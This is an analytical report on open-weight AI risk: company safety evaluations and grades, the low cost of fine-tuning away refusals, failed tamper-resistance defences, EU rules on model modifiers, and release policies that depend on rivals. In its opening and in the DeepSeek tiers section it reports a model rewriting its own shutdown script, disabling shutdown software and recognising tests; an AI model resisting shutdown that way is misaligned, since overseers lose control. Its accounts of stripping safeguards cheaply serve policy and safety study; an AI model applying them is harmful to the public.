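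The shutdown result needs some caution because Concordia AI found that the model often recognised when it was being tested, including in the shutdown test, which may make a model behave better or worse than it otherwise would. The model also showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long periods, so rewriting a script in a test is far from escaping control. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported in October that, according to a Chinese safety group, DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier versions but could still disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring.

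DeepSeek's weaker protection matters less than it would on a stronger model. Concordia AI found that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. It could help a person find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. An attacker choosing among open-weight models would probably do better with GLM-5.3.

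DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the evaluation, though Concordia AI says the company agreed the fee in advance and had no say in the design or the findings. Asking for outside scrutiny and allowing unflattering results to appear is a form of care. But if "0813" is a date, like the "0424" in the predecessor's name, the report came out more than three months after the model, too late to warn anyone before release.

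### Testing before release

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of what companies do before a release. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on that evidence. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta got a D+, and xAI got a D-. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral each got an F.

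The three leaders test versions of their models that do not refuse, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do. They also bring in outside testers and pay people who find security problems. Meta does some of this. Reviewers found large gaps in xAI's testing, including a lack of data on how well its models can do AI research. They found almost nothing to assess at the remaining companies.

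Even the leaders leave out some important tests. None of the nine ran a controlled experiment on how much its flagship model improved people's ability to cause harm, which would give the most direct evidence on whether a novice could make a pathogen with its help. Almost none obtained a genuinely independent review of its evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had used the model widely before external testing finished. The leaders' C+ is measured against an absolute standard, so followers could match them without being especially careful.

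Some followers have done more since June. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 during the two-week delay before it published the model's weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good...* (2026).

On 3 December DeepSeek published a risk policy that requires it to retest a model without the host's safeguards before releasing the weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). This requirement fixes the mistake of testing only the protected service. It is still less demanding than OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, because switching off a host's filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place.

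### Published policies and internal practice

Five of the nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published safety frameworks when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence. In these documents, a developer sets out which dangers it looks for and what it will do if it finds them. The table gives some of the institute's grades, with an overall score out of 4.3.

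| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

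If every company scoring below Google DeepMind counts as a follower, the six followers average 0.75 and the three frontier developers average 2.32. Nationality makes almost no difference among the followers, since the three Chinese companies average 0.74 and Meta, xAI and Mistral average 0.77. Keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee care either, since xAI sells closed models and scored lower than two Chinese companies known for open ones. xAI has a framework, but reviewers found that nobody had clear authority to act on its thresholds, which made them "effectively non-binding".

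DeepSeek was graded F for having no safety framework, but it now has one. The 12-page summary of the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation and loss of control, and sets separate conditions for releasing weights. An ethics committee of at least seven members must approve the riskier releases, and the people who evaluate a model must be organisationally independent of those who release it. Like most frameworks published by American companies, the policy relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits. DeepSeek is not yet known to have withheld a model because of it.

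The grades depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, and the Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. Disclosure seems to affect the gap between companies. On risk assessment, which relies on companies' descriptions of their own testing, OpenAI is more than two full grade points above Z.ai. On current harms, which draws on benchmark results and public incidents, their grades are C and C-. But the two categories also measure different things. Lawsuits and military contracts lower the current harms grades of companies with many customers, so the true gap in safety could be larger than the gap in those grades.

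Disclosure alone doesn't raise a company's score much. Z.ai answered the institute's survey and Alibaba Cloud did not, but their overall scores are almost identical. On some indicators, companies also score higher for sharing the institute's outlook. One such indicator is whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

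Chinese companies partly follow government rules in areas where American companies write their own policies, so the institute gave its reviewers a summary of those rules to make the comparison fairer. Graham Webster of Stanford University, cited by The Next Web, says Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. A Chinese developer could comply with all of them and still publish a model that helps with a cyber or biological attack.

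Very little is public about security at any of these companies, so the institute did not try to grade how well they protect their weights from theft. Security is the part of internal practice where frontier developers most need to be better than followers, because they have more worth stealing. An open-weight developer has little reason to guard a model it is about to publish, though it does need to guard one it has decided to hold back.

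The frontier developers' lead in published policy has also become less secure. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a dangerous threshold. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do, and OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if rivals behave differently. Under such policies, a careless competitor close behind can lead a frontier developer to lower its own standards.

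## Who is the developer once anyone can modify the weights?

A company's tests and policies cover the model it trained. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with a modest budget can change how the model behaves and upload the changed version for others to use. The least careful developer of a dangerous model may therefore be someone who has never trained a model from scratch.

### How little it costs to change a model

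Pre-training builds a model's knowledge and abilities, while fine-tuning mostly changes how the model uses them. Jain and colleagues (2023) described the typical result of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" over abilities that stay much the same. Refusals are largely such a wrapper, so someone can remove them without teaching the model anything new.

A standard approximation for the computing needed to train a language model is

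C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and C is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. If someone fine-tunes all of a model's weights, N is the same as in pre-training. The cost of the change, as a share of the original training, is then just the ratio of the two amounts of text.

The real figures in this comparison come from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, then attacked them by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text. The second column of the table applies an attack of the same size to a hypothetical model closer to commercial scale.

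| | Research model | Invented larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 6.9 billion | 100 billion |
| Original training text | 550 billion tokens | 20 trillion tokens |
| Original training compute | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Compute to fine-tune on 305 million tokens | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Fine-tuning as a share of the original | 1 part in 1,800 | 1 part in 66,000 |

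The real attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or about $140 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour. It was larger than any attack O'Brien and colleagues found in comparable earlier research, because it was meant to put knowledge into models that lacked it. Removing refusals takes much less text. Modifiers can cut the cost further by training a small set of extra weights instead of the whole model. Some methods need almost no training, because they find and suppress the internal pattern that accompanies a refusal.

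For the largest models, getting hardware with enough memory is a bigger obstacle than the amount of computing. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro fill terabytes of memory, and fine-tuning a model generally needs more memory than running it. But someone modifying the model can rent the machines for a short time, and only one person or group has to do this, because everyone else can download the result.

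### Removing safeguards on purpose and losing them by accident

In 2023, Qi and colleagues, among others, found that fine-tuning a model on a few harmful examples was enough to suppress the refusals it had learned in safety training. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could unintentionally weaken refusals.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. It tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and method and kept the one that made the model most harmful. An automated judge scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0, for no help, to 1, for specific and convincing help. The researchers ignored any setting that cut a model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth, because a badly damaged model may agree to every request but be useless to an attacker.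 Without that rule, one model's accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Those with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defences reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models were no more resistant in smaller trials with a few dozen harmful examples, where a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93. The judge measured how helpful the answers looked, and these models are far less capable than the best open-weight models of 2026, so the scores show how easily refusals can be removed rather than how much harm the tampered models could do.

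Accidental damage also occurred, but it was smaller. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 0.85 after malicious tampering and 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data. The second figure is probably higher than an ordinary company would get, because Hossain and colleagues chose the most harmful of the 40 settings in both cases, whereas a company would choose the one that worked best for its own task.

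Someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals will keep testing until none are left, but someone who weakens them by accident usually doesn't know it. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on its claims will check whether the new version handles claims better, and has no obvious reason to ask it about weapons. Accidental changes like this add little to the risk of the worst misuse, since a determined attacker can find or make a model with no refusals at all. They matter more for opportunists, and for customers who assume that the insurer's model is as careful as the original. They are also much easier to prevent, because the insurer can include safety examples in its training data and repeat the original developer's refusal tests before deploying the new version.

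### Why training models to resist tampering has mostly failed

If safety training survived fine-tuning, an open-weight developer's caution would carry over to every modified version. Several groups have tried to make it survive by simulating attacks during training. One method, TAR, repeatedly fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack works less well. Another approach, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material so that the model can't produce a coherent answer.

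Inventors of such defences often report that their methods withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. A step is one adjustment of the weights and usually covers several examples, so the two figures are closer than they look. But even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

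Hossain and colleagues tested five defended versions of Llama that the defences' inventors had published. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on the knowledge test from about 45% to 18%, a loss few developers would accept for so little protection. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

The researchers then applied seven defences themselves. Four left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of an undefended model's. Two others lowered Llama models' scores on the knowledge test to between 7% and 9% but did not stop them from giving harmful answers. The defences worked better against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. After some tuning, a defence called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Neither of the two tuned defences kept any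 model's score below 0.82 against the full attack.

Defences like these may therefore help against accidental loss of safeguards or a half-hearted attempt to remove them. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can at best make removing them burdensome. Attackers have an advantage because they choose their method after the developer has published the model, and the defences train the model against only a few of the possible methods.

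### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered the pre-training text, so that an attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge. Their filter searched for terms that a language model had picked out of 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. More than 90% of the pre-training documents contained too few of these terms to need further review.

The stricter version of the filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the documents for the main part of pre-training. A milder version, used in the final part of pre-training, passed flagged documents to a small classifier that kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

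The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects, but no better than chance on biology questions without multiple-choice answers. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on sensitive biology text, more than ten times as much as models protected only after pre-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective.

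A 10,000-step attack still costs $140. The data would probably cost an attacker more. O'Brien and colleagues had a ready-made collection of biology papers, which was part of a set of data and tests that cost its creators over $200,000. Those papers were a fairly harmless stand-in for truly dangerous material, which an attacker would need experts to find and check. That would stop most hobbyists, but perhaps not a government or a well-funded group.

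Filtered models can also use information supplied to them, and O'Brien and colleagues found that they answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the passage this way, but no combination of defences held when the models were both fine-tuned and given the text. A person who can already find the right passage may not gain much from a model that repeats it. A model that can search and combine hundreds of papers would be more useful, but O'Brien and colleagues did not test that.

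The models were small and less capable than others of their size, and answering multiple-choice questions about viruses is very different from laboratory work. It is also unclear whether a larger model could work out the missing knowledge from harmless text. Filtering doesn't work for every kind of harm, and it seems to suppress precise scientific knowledge much better than general tendencies such as toxicity. Cybersecurity may be harder to filter than biology because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills, although Moonshot AI has tried removing cyber data.

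### OpenAI's attack on its own model

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's pre-release tests of altered versions of gpt-oss. The researchers assumed an attacker who couldn't train such a model from scratch but had expert staff, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. They altered the model with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system.

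An extra round of training that rewarded the model for complying was enough to bring its refusal rate close to zero and left its general abilities intact.

For biology, the team also trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. On long-form questions about making biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had judged an earlier model, o3, to be below its "High" danger level. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the rest. On outside tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and three to five points ahead of a DeepSeek model with a browser.

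Training on 264 hacking challenges barely improved the model's cyber skills. The model scored below o3 on every test, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the failures came from managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, rather than from a lack of hacking skill. A panel inside OpenAI reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level in either field, which contributed to the decision to publish.

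The biology gains came partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it had a browser, and neither change helped much with hacking. So in this case, even an expensive modification affected the model's willingness to help more than its abilities. The original developer therefore bears much of the responsibility for a model's abilities, even if someone else decides how it behaves.

The study may have underestimated the worst case. Wallace and colleagues used small training sets and simple tools, and they did not try restoring the text OpenAI had filtered out. They also left rival open-weight models unaltered, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it probably was. The reassuring result for cyberattacks doesn't apply to newer releases. GLM-5.3 can write working exploits before anyone fine-tunes it, so an attacker starts with a much more capable model.

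Filtering worked less well for OpenAI than for O'Brien and colleagues. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training text and removed some hazardous material, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. The most likely explanation is that a model trained on half of a large dataset still learns most of what it would from the whole. Casper and colleagues likewise suggest that the success of filtering depends on how developers do it, and note that developers rarely publish enough detail for a proper comparison.

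Few other developers report trying anything similar. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. Six documents mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing a maliciously fine-tuned version of its model, and nobody mentioned training a model to resist tampering. Some companies may have done such work without describing it.

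### How many modified models there are, and who hosts them

Nobody has a full count of modified models, because people can keep them on their own machines. The best evidence comes from public repositories, above all Hugging Face. According to Stanford HAI, 63% of the new derivatives there in September 2025 were built on Chinese models. Uploads based on Alibaba's models outnumbered those based on models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI combined. The care Alibaba takes before a release therefore affects many other people's models.

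Most derivatives are probably harmless adaptations, such as versions for a particular language or profession. But Casper and colleagues report that modifiers have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Such models are often labelled "uncensored", but the word can mean different things. In 2025, the search company Perplexity published an uncensored version of DeepSeek's R1 to remove Chinese political censorship, which is very different from removing refusals to help with weapons.

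Repositories such as Hugging Face, which store the model files, can see who uploaded a model and how often it is downloaded, but not what anyone does with it afterwards. Downloads of gpt-oss-120b alone exceed three million a month, though one user or automated system may account for many of them. Inference companies, which run open-weight models for customers, receive every request those customers send, so they can restore the safeguards that are possible when a company hosts a model.

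Hugging Face has content rules but struggles to find the models that break them. People may upload thousands of models in a day, and testing each one properly takes time and computing power. Researchers can sometimes work out from a model's weights which model it was built from, but doing that for the whole site would take millions of comparisons. Current methods also can't handle models made by merging several others. Hidden markers in a model's output could also help identify it, but common modifications, including fine-tuning, can make them undetectable.

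### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, test their models against attack and report serious incidents. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, explains that the Act doesn't settle who the provider is once someone else has modified the model.

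Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, its capabilities or the large-scale risk it poses. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* calls this the core test. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a change as significant if it takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

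Modifiers often don't know that figure, so the Commission also set fallback thresholds. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* lists these as a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models in the highest-risk class and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. The firm adds that the modifier and the original provider may both have duties.

The Commission wanted to limit the burden on the many European businesses that adapt existing models. A spokesperson said companies making small changes should not be "unduly burdened", according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Even a modifier above the threshold has to document only the change and the new training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The guidelines are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively,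 but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

The rule still appears to be in place. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the treatment of modifiers. The firm gives 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, so the Commission may have issued a newer version, but the firm mentions no new threshold.

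Some of this may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission's plans for 2026 included a review of compute thresholds, although the review may cover only the threshold for the highest-risk models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that newer answers from the Commission's AI Office indicate that duties may vary with how much a model is modified and who controls the resulting system.

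A harmful change can use far less compute than the threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. For the research model in the earlier comparison, that threshold is 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 600 times what the biology attack used. For the hypothetical larger model, it is about 22,000 times what the same attack used. A modifier would have to fine-tune the larger model on nearly seven trillion tokens to cross the threshold. Someone who removed its refusals by fine-tuning on a million tokens would use almost seven million times less compute than that, and a method that suppresses refusals without training would use almost no training compute.

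The gap also widens as developers train on more text, because the line rises with the size of the original training run, but removing refusals doesn't necessarily cost more. Only a modifier with a budget like that of the attacker OpenAI imagined might come close to the line. If a model cost $5 million to train, spending another $2 million on training it further would cross it. A company that gave a model enough further training in Finnish could become a provider without making the model any more dangerous.

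In principle, a small but harmful change could still meet the core test, because the compute figure is only indicative. This is unlikely, since the Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it identifies using the one-third line. Although this approach is sensible for deciding who has to write technical documentation, it is poorly suited to finding the people who make models more dangerous.

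### Holding the developer, the modifier or the host responsible

The argument for holding the original developer responsible is that it can foresee that others will remove the model's refusals. Hossain and colleagues stripped the safeguards from every model they tried, so a developer that publishes a capable model should expect a version without refusals to circulate. The developer is also the only one who can filter the pre-training text, or test an altered version before strangers have the weights. Liability would give private companies a reason to build safeguards that resist tampering, which Casper and colleagues note they currently have little incentive to do.

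Holding the developer liable for everything anyone does with its weights would go too far. A well-funded modifier might add skills the developer couldn't have predicted, and unlimited liability would probably end most open release, along with the research and private use that depend on it. A narrower duty would cover what an attacker could foreseeably do to the model at a realistic cost. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is a reasonable example of how a developer could meet that duty.

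Modifiers who remove safeguards on purpose are the most obviously at fault, but they are also the hardest to hold to account, because an anonymous uploader may live anywhere and could not pay for a catastrophe. A duty on modifiers would work better for firms that weaken a model by accident, because these firms are identifiable, have assets, and could run a standard set of refusal tests at little cost. But they fall well below the one-third threshold, so the Act's rules for model providers mostly don't apply to them. Its separate rules for high-risk uses can apply, but only in areas such as employment or law enforcement, and most of those rules don't take effect until December 2027.

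Organizations that host models are fewer and easier to find than people who modify them. An inference company can refuse to run models whose safeguards have been removed, and a repository can take down models advertised that way. These measures would do little against a determined attacker with a private copy, but they could prevent much opportunistic misuse. Repositories would also sometimes remove legitimate research models, especially if the law punished them for missing a dangerous model but not for deleting a harmless one.

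These duties can overlap. Hacker and Holweg propose "federated compliance" for modified models in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. Casper and colleagues point out that several parties in different countries often modify an open-weight model in turn, which makes it harder to tell who caused a harm. Each company in such a chain would need to know what the previous one had changed and tested.

The EU has one rule that applies regardless of how much computing was used. The Digital Omnibus banned AI systems that create sexual abuse images of children or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. As Mayer Brown explains, the ban covers anyone who places a system on the EU market for that purpose or without reasonable measures to prevent it, and anyone who uses one to make such images. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Someone who turns an image model into such a system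 is therefore covered, however little training it took.

Reasonable measures would be hard to define if that approach were extended to weapons or cyberattacks. If training on a few dozen examples can remove a model's refusals, a court could decide that refusals alone are not a reasonable measure for a model with dangerous knowledge. The developer would then have to filter out that knowledge, keep the weights private or show that the altered model could do little harm.

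A single user may be enough to cause harm with a pathogen, and only the original developer can act before the first copy of the model is out, so the developer should probably bear most of the responsibility for that risk. Duties on hosts and commercial modifiers could do much more to reduce everyday harms that grow with the number of users, since most people will use a model through a company that the law can reach.

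## Do release rules depend on what others have already released?

Only the original developer can act before the first copy of a model is out, so its release rule matters a great deal. Few open-weight developers had published a rule before the second half of 2026. Since then, Z.ai has delayed a release, Moonshot AI has removed some training data, and DeepSeek has written a policy. Moonshot and DeepSeek both judged their models partly by what other companies had already released, and some frontier developers have written similar clauses. A careless developer can loosen such a rule for everyone else by publishing a stronger model.

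### Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's missing data

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 in controlled environments to look for security holes, Axios reported in August. The model did so well that the company held back its weights for two weeks. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It came behind both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real vulnerabilities into working attacks.

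Z.ai announced the length of the delay at the start, which suggests that it had already decided to publish and was only deciding how. It spent part of the time strengthening safeguards that people can remove from a downloaded copy, and it acknowledged that it could not control what anyone did with the weights. With the follower hazard of 2% a year from the earlier worked example, a two-week delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The delay probably did more for the security partners with early access than for the safeguards. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 are of high or critical severity.

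Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro by changing what the model learned. It removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning environments but kept general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Moonshot also trained a similar version without the cuts and tested both on finding and exploiting software flaws. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81.0%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate.

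The released model is still much better at hacking than the one it replaced. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 solved only 33.3% of the same tasks. The uncut version improved on that by 57 percentage points and the released version by 48, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain. If fine-tuning can close the gap between the two versions, a well-funded modifier could bring the published weights to roughly the uncut version's score of 90.5%.

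Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open-weight model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks. The uncut Kimi K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score, and the released version fell just short of it. If Moonshot meant the frontier of open-weight models, the cuts were about as large as they needed to be, and they would have been unnecessary if a rival had already released a stronger model. If it meant the frontier of all models, it could have cut less, since it says Kimi K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models.

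Moonshot may have had legal reasons too. A week earlier, China had proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities. Alibaba and Tencent have since said that they will also reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网.

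### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek made the comparison with other companies' models explicit in the risk policy it published on 3 December. By the next day the document had disappeared from the company's transparency page, and 观察者网 described it from copies that social media users had saved. It is unclear whether DeepSeek is revising the policy, has withdrawn it or removed it for another reason.

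Under the policy, DeepSeek tests each model for four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each, the evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, they must repeat the tests with the host's safeguards switched off (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*). In Concordia AI's shutdown test, for example, DeepSeek's model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script at a rate of 12% with those safeguards and 40% without them, and the 40% rate would be the relevant one for a download. DeepSeek approves downloads and its own hosted service separately, so it can offer a model to customers without publishing the weights.

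The evaluators then compare the model in each area with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed models. They ignore overall rankings because a model that is mediocre in general may still lead in one dangerous skill. They use the comparison to place the model in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety evaluation |
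| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict precautions and committee approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

DeepSeek uses a red-line analysis to assess how close the remaining risk is to a level it considers unacceptable. It takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which defines each one by where people use the model, who poses the threat, and what the model enables them to do.

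*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the L2 conditions. DeepSeek must prefer precautions that still work after release, which could include removing dangerous training data but not a filter on its own servers. It must also finish the tests run without host safeguards and consider publishing in stages. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

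刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek's ethics committee has a chair, two deputy chairs and members from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Some members will therefore be judging a release that their own teams want. DeepSeek can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. It promises to explain each decision briefly in the model's documentation, but ChinaTechNews notes that it does not commit to publishing the full safety-margin analysis for its strongest models, so outsiders would have to trust its judgement in the cases where a mistake would matter most.

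A model's tier also depends on which test the evaluators use, so a developer that wanted a lighter review could find a respectable benchmark to justify one. If DeepSeek's rule had applied to GLM-5.3, the CyberGym result would have put the model in L3, because it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the ExploitBench result would have put it in L2. Epoch AI's cyber index, which placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models, also points to L2.

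### How another company's release changes a model's tier

Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of a dangerous skill and the best closed model scores 90. A developer that follows DeepSeek's rule has a new model that scores 70. This model is in L2, so the developer must carry out a red-line analysis and get the committee's approval.

Another company, which has no such rule, then publishes a model that scores 75. The first developer's model still scores 70 and is as dangerous as before, but it is now weaker than the strongest open-weight model. It therefore drops to L1, and the developer may publish it under standard procedures.

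Something similar could have happened last summer. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, GLM-5.2 averaged step 11 of The Last Ones and Kimi K3 averaged step 17. A model that averaged step 14 would have been in L2 for cyberattacks until Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, and in L1 afterwards. The two releases were only six weeks apart. When stronger open-weight models appear that often, a developer whose committee is reluctant to approve a release may only have to wait until another developer's release moves its model into L1.

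So the least careful developer can influence the risk from its own model and, without meaning to, determine how closely the developers behind it examine theirs. Careful developers can have the same effect, because once a committee has approved a model that scores 75, a model that scores 74 needs no special approval.

Closed models affect the rule too. In the example, a model that scores 92 is in L3 while the best closed model scores 90. If a frontier developer then releases a closed model that scores 98, the model that scored 92 drops to L2, and DeepSeek no longer has to document a safety margin before publishing it. This is harder to justify than the drop from L2 to L1, because the new model's host can monitor and ban users, and attackers have gained nothing equivalent to a download. A frontier developer that advances quickly therefore relaxes DeepSeek's strictest condition, however carefully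 it protects its own model.

### Similar clauses in frontier and EU rules

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In the worked example, this last condition would stop OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the careless company's level, though they could still end up weaker than OpenAI would have chosen alone.

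Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a comparable clause. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without adequate protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because doing so would add little to a risk that already existed. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Anthropic's 2026 promise to consider a pause depends even more on what its competitors do.

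Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 contains a broader version. The company described its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, and said it might not follow them itself unless other developers adopted similar ones, because some precautions protect society only if everyone takes them. This reasoning is fair for protecting weights against theft, since a thief will go to whichever company guards a comparable model least well. It is weaker for precautions against accidents, because a company that prevents its own accident reduces the total risk whatever its rivals do.

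Meta's 2025 framework defined danger in terms of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that helped someone cause a catastrophe would not meet that definition if another available model could have helped just as much.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act, also relaxes some duties based on comparisons with other models. A developer can skip the independent outside evaluation the code normally requires if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. But a model released since the code appeared can be a reference only if it has completed the code's full risk assessment and its risks were acceptable. The developer relying on the comparison must also know enough about the reference model's abilities and safeguards. A careless company's release would therefore not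 normally qualify as a reference. In the worked example, the model that scores 70 would still need its review.

These clauses can also reinforce each other. Suppose DeepSeek publishes a model as capable as the best closed ones, after finding a safety margin that outsiders can't check. If OpenAI considered the model's safeguards inadequate, it could cite the release as a reason to relax its own safeguards. If OpenAI then released a stronger closed model, DeepSeek's L3 threshold would rise. Both companies' precautions could weaken even if each followed its own rule honestly.

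### Does withholding an available capability prevent any harm?

The case for relative rules is that withholding a model prevents little harm when people already have one at least as capable. If a model that scores 75 is already on thousands of computers, an attacker who wants the best tool will use it. Withholding a model that scores 70 would mostly hurt hospitals and researchers who could have used it, and they would turn to the careless company's model instead.

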